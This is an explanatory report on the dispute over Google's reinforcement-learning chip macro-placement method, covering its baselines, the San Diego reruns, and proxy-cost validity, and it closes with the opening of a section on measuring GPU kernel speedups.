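In June 2021, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*) reported that Google's AI system could lay out parts of a computer chip in under six hours, with results "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics." Only Google had the chip designs, so this claim was much harder to check than the novelty of the crystals from GNoME and A-Lab, which anyone with access to the right databases could check. The paper compared the method with Google's own chip designers, with an academic program called RePlAce, and with simulated annealing, an optimization technique from the 1980s. Critics have objected to all three comparisons, and to the lack of a fourth with the commercial placement software that chip companies buy.

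### Why a layout is hard to score

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a computing core. Each block in Google's tests contained up to a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memories, and millions of standard cells, the tiny circuits that carry out basic logic. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go. A bad arrangement can make the wires connecting these parts too long or crowd too many of them into one area.

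The number of possible arrangements is enormous. For 1,000 clusters of components on a grid of 1,000 squares it is over 10²⁵⁰⁰, compared with 10³⁶⁰ for the game of Go. Judging even one arrangement is slow. Designers care about timing (whether signals arrive before the chip's clock ticks again), power and area. To measure these, software has to place all the standard cells and plan the wires, and a designer may wait up to 72 hours for the result. A system that learns by trial and error needs tens of thousands of results, so Google's used a proxy cost that a computer can calculate quickly. It has three parts:

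- Wire length. For each set of connected parts, the computer finds the smallest rectangle that contains them and adds its width to its height. Parts at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) fit in a rectangle 3 wide and 2 high, so the estimate is 5.
- Congestion, or how much of the available wiring space the wires would use, averaged over the most crowded tenth of the grid.
- Density, or how full the grid squares are.

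The total is

cost = wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density,

where λ and γ set how much the last two parts count. Mirhoseini and colleagues set both to 0.01. The default weight for density in the code Google later released is 1.0, according to Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, although the paper and the code may measure density on different scales.

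The proxy cost includes no direct measure of timing or power. Shorter wires tend to help with both, but the San Diego group behind that assessment found only a weak link between the proxy cost and the final measurements. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that weak links of this kind are common in machine learning.

### How the method works

Google's method uses reinforcement learning and treats each layout as a game:

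1. Software groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the block into a grid, on average about 30 squares by 30.
2. An agent, which is a neural network, places the macros one at a time, largest first, each centred on a grid square. It cannot choose a square where the macro would overlap another or make the area more than 60% full.
3. A second algorithm places the clusters of standard cells. It treats the wires as springs that pull connected parts together and pushes overlapping parts apart.
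4. The computer calculates the proxy cost. The reward is the negative of this cost, and the agent receives nothing before the last macro is in place.
5. The computer adjusts the network so that choices that led to high rewards become more likely, and the next game begins.

At the end, the researchers fixed the macros in position and had a commercial tool place the individual standard cells. They used the tool's estimates of timing, power, area and wiring as the final scores.

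The agent can also practise on other blocks first, which is called pre-training. For the main results, it pre-trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, then trained for up to six hours on each of five TPU blocks it had not seen. On Ariane, an open-source processor, the pre-trained agent finished learning more than 30 hours sooner than one without pre-training.

Markov (2023) objected in *The False Dawn* that the claim of "under six hours" leaves out the agent's pre-training. Igor Markov is a chip-layout specialist at Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. If one graphics processor counts as ten ordinary processors, as Mirhoseini and colleagues assume, training on one block took up to 1,920 processor-hours and pre-training took 19,200. Leaving out the pre-training is reasonable if Google reuses the agent on many blocks, but the five test blocks alone would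 not justify it.

### Google's own designers

The human baseline consisted of the layouts Google had used in its previous TPU. Google's design team had refined them over several months with feedback from a commercial tool. The researchers used measurements the team sent them for its best layouts rather than rerunning the layouts themselves. According to the paper, the team may have used a slightly different version of the software.

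The paper gives seven measurements for each of the five blocks. The table counts the blocks on which the AI's layout was strictly better.

| Measurement | Better than the designers | Better than RePlAce |
|---|---|---|
| Worst timing violation | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Total timing violations | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Area | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Power | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Wire length | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Horizontal congestion | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
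| Vertical congestion | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Layouts described as "comparable" could therefore differ substantially. On the second block, the AI's wires were 6% shorter than the designers', but its total timing violations were 73% larger. Both layouts still met Google's requirements. The area row is the least informative because the method does not try to reduce area.

Markov also pointed out that five blocks is a small sample and that timing results are noisy. When the San Diego group repeated runs of Google's method on one test chip, the total timing violations typically varied by more than half of their average. The 2021 paper measured variation between runs only for the proxy cost, where it was small.

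The paper does not say how experienced the human designers were or how many hours they worked, and Markov asked whether the "months" included waiting for other teams to change the design. The pictures of the layouts are deliberately blurred. Nobody outside Google can give the same blocks to other engineers, or ask the original team to spend another week on them. Still, Google built real chips from these layouts, and the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project, so the designers had strong reason to do good work. The comparison of quality is therefore probably fair. The comparison of speed is much weaker, because nobody recorded the designers' time the way they recorded the computer's.

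### RePlAce

RePlAce is a program that researchers at the University of California, San Diego published in 2019. It spreads components out by treating them as electric charges that repel each other, while keeping the wires short. Mirhoseini and colleagues called it the state of the art. They ran it themselves on the same five blocks and scored its layouts with the same commercial tool. They judged three of the five layouts unusable because the timing violations or the congestion were too high.

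They lowered the limit on how densely it could pack components, and they gave it the clustered cells that their own method used instead of millions of separate ones. They reported that both changes improved its results. They otherwise kept the default settings and did not use its option for improving timing.

Markov objected to the clustering because programs like RePlAce do best with millions of small movable parts, and grouping the parts removes their main advantage. Mirhoseini and colleagues had found the opposite on their blocks, but they published only the clustered results, and nobody else has the blocks. The timing option also matters, because RePlAce's layouts for two of the three unusable blocks had timing violations well above Google's limit, though Google's agent was not optimizing timing either.

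RePlAce took less than an hour on one processor, while the agent could use 1,920 processor-hours. Running RePlAce for longer might not have helped, but the researchers could have used the extra time to try other settings, as they did for simulated annealing. RePlAce produced shorter wires than the agent on three of the five blocks, by 13% on the last one.

Goldie and colleagues have a good answer on the settings. They say that before publication they corresponded extensively with Andrew Kahng, the senior researcher behind RePlAce, to make sure they were running it properly. Kahng also reviewed the paper for *Nature* and later led the San Diego group that reran the comparison. That group now says the right version is the one built into OpenROAD, a larger open-source project. The separate version Google used was a reasonable choice at the time, because it became obsolete only in January 2021,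 two months after Google submitted its paper.

### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing starts with a layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that improves the layout's score. It also accepts some changes that worsen the score, often at first and more rarely later, which helps it escape mediocre layouts.

Google gave this baseline a generous 2,880 processor-hours of computing, spread over 80 runs of 18 hours with different settings and starting points, and kept the best results. The annealing layouts had 14.4% longer wires and 24.1% more congestion on average than the agent's. If the agent's pre-training is counted, the two methods had equal computing budgets only when that pre-training is divided among 20 new blocks.

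The comparison with annealing had other weaknesses. It used only the proxy estimates of wire length and congestion, so annealing is missing from the main table of timing, power and area. The annealing program could swap macros, flip them or shift them to a neighbouring square, but it could not move a macro directly to a distant empty spot. The paper also did not describe the program's starting layouts. A second team at Google, which included Markov, added two kinds of move and a better starting layout, and reported that annealing then usually beat the agent. Goldie and colleagues reply that an internal Google committee found that the team's data did not support its conclusions.

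Outsiders could not rerun the original baseline. Google released code for its own method in January 2022 but left out the annealing program, according to a slide from Kahng's talk described in Communications of the ACM (2023).

### The missing commercial tools

Chip companies mostly use software from firms such as Cadence and Synopsys. The 2021 paper described human experts working with these tools as the strongest baseline, and it did not compare the agent's layouts with any that the software had made by itself. This is reasonable if the experts beat the software alone, but Markov complained that the paper gave no evidence that they do.

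Goldie and colleagues later reported that in May 2020 Google compared its method with the latest versions of two leading commercial placement programs in a blind test on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts by their final measurements, without knowing which method had made them, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings.

| Rival | Blocks where Google's method won | Ties | Blocks where the rival won |
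|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial program | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Second commercial program | 15 | 4 | 1 |

The agent most often produced the best layout, followed by the human experts and then the commercial programs. This test was better than any in the 2021 paper because it used four times as many blocks and the judges did not know which method had produced each layout. But Google has not named the programs or published the scores, the settings or the time each program had. Its licence agreements with the vendors forbid public comparisons, which may explain why it withheld these details, but the result is still hard to check. Markov cites a lawsuit by a former Google researcher, which alleges that commercial tools had done better than Google's method before the paper was submitted to *Nature*.

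The licence problem has since eased. Cadence changed its policy, which allowed Kahng's group to publish its scripts for the company's tools. The group also included Cadence's macro placer among its baselines. Goldie and Mirhoseini objected in March 2023 that this program had not been available in 2020, presumably referring to its latest version. Cheng and colleagues write that Cadence has included the placer in its software since 2019. A method from 2020 can fairly be compared with the version on sale then, but not with the newest one.

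### Private test blocks

The 2021 paper compared Google's method with its rivals only on Google's own TPU blocks. It also included one public design, Ariane, which Goldie and colleagues cite in answer to complaints about secrecy. But it used Ariane only to compare the agent with and without pre-training and to see how much repeated runs varied. It gave no results for RePlAce, annealing or human designers on that chip.

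Researchers who design placement programs normally test them on public benchmarks. "Everybody has a secret sauce," Patrick Madden of Binghamton University told Communications of the ACM, and the benchmarks let people compare results without revealing their methods. Markov reports that one of *Nature*'s reviewers asked for tests on a public set from 2004, but the published paper doesn't include any.

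Goldie and colleagues answer that the public examples are out of date. The TPU blocks use manufacturing processes below 7 nanometres, while most open designs use 28, 45 or even 130. The newest processes often print a layer in several passes, so wiring becomes congested at lower densities. They also note that they tested the method on a public set from 2015 in a follow-up paper. Markov counters that estimated wire length works at any scale, since shrinking a layout shortens every wire in proportion and doesn't change how layouts rank. This is true of wire length but not of congestion, which is what Goldie and colleagues say has changed. Old benchmarks are therefore a fair test of part of the proxy cost, but it is doubtful that they fairly test the whole method. Google could have published results on them with that warning.

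The secrecy also prevents a check on the pre-training. Markov suspects that some of the 20 practice blocks closely resembled the five test blocks, perhaps as earlier versions of the same designs. He has no direct evidence, and Goldie and colleagues deny that this happened. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* explains that the agent practises on blocks from previous TPU generations. This is sensible when designing the next chip, but it would help less with a company's first chip.

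### Layouts in production chips

Google's strongest reply is that it has used the method to make chips. In June 2021, Google added a note to *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2020) saying that the method had helped design the next generation of TPUs. Goldie and colleagues have since reported that Google used 10 of the agent's layouts in the TPU v5e (design completed in August 2020), 15 in the v5p (2021), 25 in the Trillium chip (2022) and 7 in Axion, a general-purpose processor (2024). MediaTek, a large chip company, has extended the method for its own designs.

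Markov suggested that Google might have used worse layouts to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, and say it took a long time to persuade the TPU team to use the layouts. Their account is more plausible, because a worse chip would hurt Google far more than a discredited paper. The growing number of chip blocks that use the layouts is good evidence that they satisfied expert engineers who had an alternative.

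Google's use of the method in production chips is weaker evidence about the agent by itself. For the first production chip, Google improved the agent's layouts with simulated annealing, which shortened the wires by about 1% on average and brought the total time to about eight hours. A quicker program later replaced the annealing. Another company then did the detailed wiring and final optimization, which is common practice. Production use also cannot show whether RePlAce, a better annealing program or a commercial tool would have done as well on the same blocks.

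### What the 2024 addendum added

In September 2024 *Nature* published an addendum to the paper, and Google named the method AlphaChip and released a pre-trained version of the agent. Until then, outsiders who wanted to test the method with pre-training had to pre-train the agent themselves, without the 20 blocks Google used.

Cheng and colleagues cite the addendum for a step missing from the 2021 description. Before clustering the standard cells, Google had used a rough initial layout from commercial software to even out the clusters. Markov argued that the agent had therefore relied on the kind of tool it was supposed to improve on. Goldie and colleagues reply that the agent never sees the initial layout. When they repeated the process without it on one TPU block, which is not much of a test, the wires came out slightly shorter and the timing slightly worse.

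As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues still described the data and code as only partly available, because Google supplies only compiled versions of the programs that calculate the proxy cost and place the clusters. Goldie and colleagues answer that the learning code is fully open and that the compiled programs are enough to reproduce the method. Madden, still unconvinced, told Communications of the ACM that if AlphaChip works, "Google could run the benchmarks themselves."

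The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reported the new performance figures that came with the addendum. AlphaChip's wires were 3.2% shorter than the human experts' on the 10 blocks of the TPU v5e and 6.2% shorter on the 25 blocks of Trillium. The baseline was again Google's own design team, and wire length alone is a poor guide to quality. On the five blocks in the 2021 paper, the agent's wires were 2.8% shorter in total than the designers', while RePlAce's were 5.3% shorter, even though three of RePlAce's five layouts were unusable.

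## What happened when the chip-placement comparison was rerun?

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego reran Google's comparison twice. Both times, Google's AI agent mostly lost to simulated annealing, human experts and a commercial tool from Cadence. Google's researchers replied that the first rerun had severely weakened their method, and they were partly right. Undertuning can distort a rerun as easily as it can distort the original comparison. The second rerun, which a journal accepted in December 2025, corrected most of the first one's faults, and the agent still trailed. Neither rerun included Google's own chip blocks, so nobody outside the company has tested the claim that the agent beat Google's designers on those blocks.

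### What the San Diego group rebuilt

In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues started from the code Google had released in January 2022. They worked out what its two compiled programs did and wrote open versions of them. They also wrote a simulated annealing program to replace the one Google had left out.

The released code did not quite match the 2021 paper. The paper describes giving the agent's neural network information about how many registers (small storage circuits) separate two components, which affects timing, but the code gave it only the direct connections between components. The group also used weights for the proxy cost that Google's engineers suggested, which differed from those in both the paper and the code.

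The group needed designs that other people could obtain, so it prepared three open-source processors, Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot (220) and MemPool (324). It laid out each one in an open 45-nanometre process and a commercial 12-nanometre one, giving six test cases. Cadence's software then placed the standard cells around each method's macros, routed the wires and made final adjustments. The 2021 paper reported measurements from before detailed routing, so the San Diego scores are closer to those of a finished chip.

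The rerun used stronger baselines than Google's. Its annealing program could move a macro directly to a distant spot and shuffle several at once, and it began from two sensible layouts. It ran 320 searches in parallel for 12.5 hours. Engineers at IBM Research, ETH Zurich and San Diego supplied the human layouts. The rerun also included Cadence's macro placer, the kind of tool the 2021 paper left out.

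### The 2023 results

The table gives the length of the routed wires, with the agent's result set to 1. A number below 1 means the rival's wires were shorter.

| Design | Annealing | RePlAce | Cadence | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| MemPool, 45 nm | 1.02 | No result | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Ariane, 12 nm | 0.93 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
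| BlackParrot, 12 nm | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| MemPool, 12 nm | 0.99 | No result | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Cadence's software produced shorter wires than the agent in all six cases, and simulated annealing and human experts each did so in five. Nvidia's AutoDMP also produced shorter wires than the agent in all six, but it came out in 2023, so its results don't count against a claim made in 2021.

The agent did better on timing. It had smaller total timing violations than annealing in four of the six cases, and on the 45 nm Ariane it had the smallest of any method, at 26 nanoseconds. But when Cheng and colleagues ran the agent 18 more times on that design, its violations averaged 65 nanoseconds, compared with 47 for the human layout. On the 45 nm BlackParrot, the agent had much smaller violations than annealing in the main comparison (1,041 nanoseconds against 1,840), but slightly larger ones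 on average over repeated runs (1,346 against 1,250). Wire lengths varied much less than timing, and over the repeated runs annealing's wires were about a fifth shorter on both designs.

The comparison with RePlAce was closer. Goldie and colleagues point out that even the weakened agent beat RePlAce, which the 2021 paper had called the state of the art, and that RePlAce produced nothing for MemPool. RePlAce had shorter wires in three of the other four cases. The agent had smaller timing violations in three of those four and tied in the remaining one. RePlAce again ran close to its default settings. Markov notes that the group used RePlAce's fast mode and left off the option for reducing congestion.

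The agent did much worse on 17 public IBM circuits from 2004. On every circuit, its proxy cost was the highest and RePlAce's was the lowest, even though the agent trains directly on the proxy cost and RePlAce does not. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University used the San Diego results to chart wire lengths for Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar*. On average, Google's method used 35% more wire than RePlAce, and simulated annealing used 17% more.

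Markov also compared running times. The agent took 32 hours on Ariane, 51 on BlackParrot and 81 on MemPool. Annealing took 12.5 hours, and Cadence's tool took between three minutes and 1.3 hours. These figures understate Cadence's lead because its tool also placed the standard cells. But the comparison leaves out pre-training, which Google presents as the way to make the agent fast.

### An undertuned AI method

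Goldie and colleagues replied in November 2024 that the San Diego group had not run their method. They had three main complaints about how the group had trained the agent, and a fourth about the designs.

The group that reran the comparison had not pre-trained the agent on other chips. Goldie and colleagues compared this to testing AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, before it had been trained on any games.

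The group had also used far less computing power. Google's agent learned from 512 collectors, which are programs that play the placement game in parallel and pass the results to the neural network. The San Diego group used 26 collectors and half as many graphics processors as Google. It had also stopped training too early. Goldie and colleagues examined the training records that the group had posted for four of the six cases. In two, the agent was still improving when training stopped. In the other two, the error had risen sharply partway through and had not settled.

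Finally, they argued that 45 nm and 12 nm designs do not represent modern chips, much as they had dismissed the older public benchmarks. They also argued that the weights in the proxy cost would need adjusting for older processes.

When Google's researchers first complained about pre-training in 2023, the San Diego group replied, as quoted in Communications of the ACM, that it was "impossible to replicate the pre-training" because Google had not released its 20 practice blocks. Goldie and colleagues respond that pre-training only means running the method on several examples first, which the released code always allowed. Both statements are true, because the group could have pre-trained on its own designs but could not have reproduced Google's pre-training. Google's instructions also did not encourage pre-training. They gave results for training from scratch and explained that Google could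 not share the pre-trained model at the time.

The same goes for stopping training early. Markov notes that Google's guidelines for reproducing the paper never mentioned training to convergence. He cites later San Diego runs in which longer training improved some final measurements and worsened others.

The 2023 study tested what an outsider could get by following Google's instructions, not the best the method could do. The group included the senior researcher behind RePlAce and had long experience with annealing, but it was new to Google's agent. It improved the annealing program and left the agent mostly on its default settings. In 2021 Google's researchers had done the reverse, putting years into the agent and running RePlAce close to its defaults. This uneven tuning could put each group's own method ahead without any cheating.

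The San Diego study and the critical draft from a second Google team overlap, although Markov counts them as two separate evaluations that reached the same conclusion. San Diego took the extra annealing moves and the starting layouts from the Google draft, which Markov had co-written. The agreement shows that the improved annealing program works in two independent versions, but both comparisons could be unfair to the agent in the same way.

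### The second rerun

The San Diego group updated its assessment using Google's pre-trained agent, released in 2024, and the new version went through two rounds of peer review at an IEEE journal. The original study was an invited conference paper that had not been peer reviewed, which Google had also criticized.

| | Google, 2021 | First rerun, 2023 | Second rerun, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released model |
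| Collectors | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Length of training | Up to 6 hours | 200 rounds | 400 rounds |
| Manufacturing process | Below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | Mainly 12 and 7 nm |

The group added an academic 7 nm process and Google's public version of Ariane, which uses a commercial 7 nm process. It also joined two and then four copies of Ariane to test the methods on larger designs. It strengthened the annealing program with a 1994 technique that runs several searches in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best.

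The next table gives wire lengths for seven of the designs, scaled so that the pre-trained agent's is 1. The first four rows use routed wire length, and the last three use estimates made after all the cells were placed.

| Design | Agent without pre-training | Annealing | RePlAce | Cadence | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 12 nm | 1.02 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | 1.19 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
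| MemPool, 12 nm | 1.11 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 1.28 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Google's Ariane, 7 nm | 1.02 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Two copies of Ariane | 1.55 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Four copies of Ariane | Failed to learn | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

Pre-training helped, as Google had said it would. It made little difference on Ariane, the smallest design, but shortened the wires by 16% and 22% on the two versions of BlackParrot. On a design made of four copies of Ariane, the agent learned nothing useful without pre-training. Markov had argued, citing an earlier paper by Google's team, that pre-training would not improve the quality of the results. That now looks wrong for the larger designs.

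But pre-training did not change the ranking. Annealing produced shorter wires than the pre-trained agent on six of the seven designs, and Cadence's tool did so on all seven. The human layouts were much better than the agent's on BlackParrot and about equal to them on Google's Ariane. On the four designs with routed results, annealing and Cadence's tool each had smaller total timing violations than the agent on three, and the human experts did on all four. The agent's best result was on the 12 nm BlackParrot, where its violations were less than a third of Cadence's and RePlAce's and slightly smaller than annealing's.

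The agent also used far more computation. On these seven designs, it ran for 37 to 189 hours on eight GPUs and 576 CPU threads. Annealing took 7 to 11 hours on 80 threads, and Cadence's tool took at most about 1.2 hours.

Cheng and colleagues found that the agent's training was also erratic. Of two runs with the same computer, design and random seed, one could learn normally and the other fail. On a 7 nm Ariane design, total timing violations ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds in nine runs of the agent without pre-training, and from 37 to 141 in ten runs of annealing. Annealing produced wires that were 11% shorter on average, a difference about 20 times its standard error (a measure of how far an average could be off by chance). The difference in average timing was only about twice its standard error, so the evidence that annealing did better on timing is much weaker.

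Google's 2021 paper reported that pre-training saved more than 30 hours on Ariane. In San Diego's tests on three versions of Ariane, however, the agent reached a good layout in about the same time with or without pre-training. There is no agreed explanation for the difference.

### Which objections the second rerun answered

The San Diego group listed ten objections from Google's researchers and marked every one as fully answered. Several of the answers are strong, but not all of them are complete.

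The group gave one of its stronger answers to the objection from Goldie and colleagues that newer commercial software might have built on their work. It ran three versions of Cadence's placer on the 7 nm Ariane, including version 19.1, from before Google published its method. Version 19.1 produced wires 13% shorter than the average for the agent without pre-training, and the newest version did only slightly better.

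The group also had to give up one of its accusations. The 2023 study had reported that the agent benefited from the rough initial layout made by commercial software, because the wires were 7 to 10% shorter with that layout than when the group stacked every component on a single point. Goldie and colleagues called this test contrived. In the second rerun, the group trained with no initial layout, and the wires were 5% shorter than with one. The hidden use of commercial software seems to have made no difference to quality.

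Computing power may explain part of the gap. The agent still had half as many collectors and graphics processors as in Google's original experiments. But the group says that adding collectors beyond 256 brings little speed, and it matched the batch size (the amount of experience the network learns from in each step) that Google's team had credited for good results on eight processors. More hardware probably would not close a gap of 10 to 20%, but the group did not test that.

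Some objections remain. Google's engineers had recommended adjusting the proxy cost for each manufacturing process, and nobody has done so. The first study did try three sets of weights on two of the old IBM circuits, and annealing beat the agent with all three. Google also now recommends placing the standard-cell clusters with a newer program, DREAMPlace. The San Diego team tested the agent with it, left the results out of the journal paper on the reviewers' advice, and posted them online.

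The last objection is about the designs used to pre-train the agent. Google DeepMind pre-trains it on earlier TPUs before it lays out the next one, but the San Diego group applied a TPU-trained agent to unrelated processors. The group also tried pre-training an agent on flipped and shifted versions of the target design, but that agent did worse than Google's. If much of the benefit comes from pre-training on designs closely related to the new one, the public tests would not show it.

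The San Diego group, which has criticized Google's secrecy, has also been slow to share data, according to Goldie and colleagues. They say they asked the group more than ten times for the processed design files behind its 45 nm results and did not get them. The group now says that all the code and data for the journal paper are public, though the 12 nm results still appear only as ratios to protect the manufacturer's confidential data. Other researchers, including one of the journal's reviewers, have independently reproduced the annealing results. Another team at Google reproduced the agent's original results before the code came out, but as of November 2025 the San Diego group knew of no published reproduction from outside Google.

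### Good proxy scores and worse chips

The disagreement over the proxy cost matters because the agent learns only from that cost. The San Diego group used a rank correlation to measure how well the proxy predicts the final result. It takes every pair of layouts and checks whether the one with the lower proxy cost also has the better final measurement. A score of 1 means the two always agree, and 0 means the proxy does no better than a coin toss.

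Across 30 of the agent's layouts for the 7 nm Ariane, the proxy cost had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.40 with wire length, 0.32 with power, 0.09 with total timing violations and 0.05 with the worst violation. The layout with the lower proxy cost had shorter wires in about 70% of pairs, but smaller total violations in only about 55%.

Goldie and colleagues objected to an earlier version of this test because it included only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9. Restricting the range makes any correlation look weaker, and the newer test has a similar cut-off of 1.0. Goldie and colleagues also cite Nvidia's AutoDMP team, which found that similar proxy costs did track the final measurements. So the proxy may be useful for rejecting bad layouts but not for choosing among good ones.

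Comparisons between methods avoid the cut-off, and they do not support the proxy cost as a measure of layout quality. On the 12 nm BlackParrot, the human layout had a proxy cost of 1.11, much worse than the 0.83 of the pre-trained agent, which was trained to minimise that cost. Yet the human layout had 29% shorter wires and about a third of the agent's timing violations.

A group not involved in the dispute found the same problem in other methods. In *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) built ChiPBench, a test that takes each layout through the whole design process with open-source tools and then measures speed, power and area. They ran six methods on 20 circuits and called the final results "unsatisfactory", even for methods that had scored well on proxy measures. They blamed neglected factors such as regularity (how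 neatly the macros line up) and the flow of data between components.

ChiPBench is weaker evidence about Google's agent than it might seem, because the agent is not among the six methods tested. The methods labeled "AI-based" include simulated annealing as well as two programs that learn from experience. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) listed 20 circuits, 12 of which contain no macros, so only eight test macro placement. The benchmark does support the more general point that proxy scores alone don't show that a method makes better chips.

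*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes replacing the proxy, a hand-written formula, with a reward learned from experts' layouts. As its title implies, reinforcement learning had not reliably reached expert level five years after Google's paper in *Nature*.

### One method, two scores

Published results for the same method on the same measure can also differ. *Benchmarker*, a 2026 conference talk by Rana, Bacchav and colleagues, compared published wire lengths for ChiPFormer, which learns to place macros from a collection of earlier layouts. ChiPFormer's developers reported a score of 1.67 in 2023, but a 2025 paper on a rival method listed its score as 3.35. Lower is better, and the confirmed figure for RePlAce is about 2.15, so ChiPFormer is either about a fifth better than RePlAce or more than half worse, depending on the paper.

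The gap could come from a poor rerun by the rival team, a favourable measurement by the developers, or a difference in the circuit files. Nobody can tell which, because ChiPFormer's layouts are not available. If they were, anyone could measure the wires in a few minutes without retraining the model.

Madden, who wrote the talk with seven others, had seen this before. Around 2000, he collected published results for chip placement and found that they were inconsistent with each other. He emailed about a dozen groups to ask how they measured wire length, and all of them said they used the standard method, but there wasn't one. Some groups had moved the connection points at the chip's edge or used a different number of rows, and differences in file format alone could change a result fourfold. Comparisons improved after 2005, when the field began holding annual contests in which independent experts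 checked every layout. According to Rana and colleagues, many of the old problems have returned with AI methods.

### The contests

In a contest, each team submits its own method, so no team can be suspected of running another's badly. Markov cites a 2023 contest on macro placement, whose organizers said that Google's work had inspired it. The entries were scored on 198 hidden designs, and the top six teams all used traditional optimization without machine learning. Google did not enter. The scoring penalized any method that took more than ten minutes, which suits traditional programs and rules out an agent that trains for hours on each design. The result is therefore weak evidence about Google's method, though it is good evidence about fast placement.

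The *macro place challenge 2026* (2026), run by the chip-design start-up Partcl and the trading firm Hudson River Trading, allowed an hour for each circuit. It used the San Diego group's scoring program and took the group's annealing and RePlAce results as baselines. It first ranked entries by average proxy cost on the 17 IBM circuits. The top seven then went through a full design process on 45 nm designs, some of them hidden. The entry that most improved timing and area over the two baselines would win $20,000.

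Team Archgen won the first stage with a score of 0.9507, according to Venkat, in *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*. The San Diego results put the other methods on the same scale:

| Method | Average proxy cost on the 17 IBM circuits |
|---|---|
| Google's agent, without pre-training | 2.43 |
| Simulated annealing | 2.13 |
| RePlAce | 1.46 |
| Archgen, 2026 | 0.95 |

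Archgen's program generated several starting layouts, some with the help of an existing placement program, and kept the most promising. It then tried small moves one at a time and accepted only those that lowered the exact proxy cost. It did not use reinforcement learning. In its runs on graphics processors, it evaluated 11.7 million moves and accepted about 2%. By mid-May, a week before the deadline, more than 30 teams had reported scores better than RePlAce's, and none of the methods described on the leaderboard used reinforcement learning.

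The 35% lead over RePlAce is not a fair measure of progress in chip design. The contest scored placements on a proxy cost that RePlAce does not use, whereas Archgen tuned its program to that cost on the same 17 public circuits. The contest's second stage was meant to correct for this, but Venkat gives no timing or area results from it. The organizers' final measurements have not yet confirmed the lead, so Archgen's record is so far only on the proxy cost.

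### What a decisive test would need

The reruns have settled some of the dispute. On the public designs, Google's agent usually produces longer wiring than good simulated annealing or Cadence's tool, and it uses many times as much computation. Pre-training narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The 2021 comparison with annealing was therefore too weak to support the claim that reinforcement learning had overtaken older optimization methods. Human experts clearly beat the agent on the larger designs and roughly match it on small ones.

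The reruns do not settle how well the agent performs on Google's TPU blocks after training on earlier ones. The best evidence for that is still Google's blind test on 20 of those blocks, in which the agent usually beat two commercial programs, but nobody outside the company can check it. The two sets of results are compatible, because an agent trained on TPU blocks could be very good at laying out the next TPU and mediocre at other chips.

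Google could settle the matter by lending blocks from a retired TPU generation to an independent laboratory under a confidentiality agreement. The San Diego group's 12 nm results show that a laboratory can publish useful ratios without revealing the underlying numbers. Each method's developers would tune it within the same total budget, which would include pre-training. The laboratory would fully route every layout before scoring it, without knowing which method had produced it.

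A new comparison would also need to repeat the runs many times. In the San Diego tests, nine runs on one design still left the agent's average timing violations uncertain by about 18%, so a single run per block, as in the 2021 paper, could not settle a dispute about timing. Testing a few public designs as well would show whether the agent's advantage, if it has one, extends beyond Google's own chips.

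## AI-written GPU kernels were faster than what?

Anyone with the right graphics processor can time a GPU kernel in minutes, so claims about kernels should be easier to settle than claims about Google's chip layouts. Yet in February 2025 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced kernels 10 to 100 times faster than standard code, and apologized a few days later. A faulty test had produced some of the largest speedups, and others were real but measured against a poor baseline.

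Most published speedups compare a new kernel with PyTorch, the software library most researchers use to write neural networks. PyTorch can run the same operation in several ways, some many times faster than others, so a kernel described as "faster than PyTorch" may be a large improvement or almost none, depending on which way it was compared with.

### How a speedup is computed

The speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the new kernel's. If the baseline takes 10 milliseconds and the new kernel takes 4, the speedup is 2.5. A speedup below 1 means the new kernel is slower. "32% faster" usually means a speedup of 1.32, which shortens the running time by about 24%, since 1/1.32 is about 0.76.

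Average speedups over many kernels can mislead. If one kernel is ten times faster than its baseline and another is ten times slower, their speedups are 10 and 0.1. The ordinary average is 5.05, which looks like a large gain. The geometric mean, √(10 × 0.1), is 1, which better describes a gain and a loss of equal size. Leaving out the kernels that failed raises either kind of average.

### From standard PyTorch to expert code

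By default, PyTorch runs in "eager" mode, launching a separate kernel for each operation and writing each intermediate result to the GPU's memory. This is the weakest baseline in common use, but it is not weak for every operation. For matrix multiplication, PyTorch calls cuBLAS, a library that Nvidia's specialists have tuned for years. Eager mode loses more time on sequences of operations.

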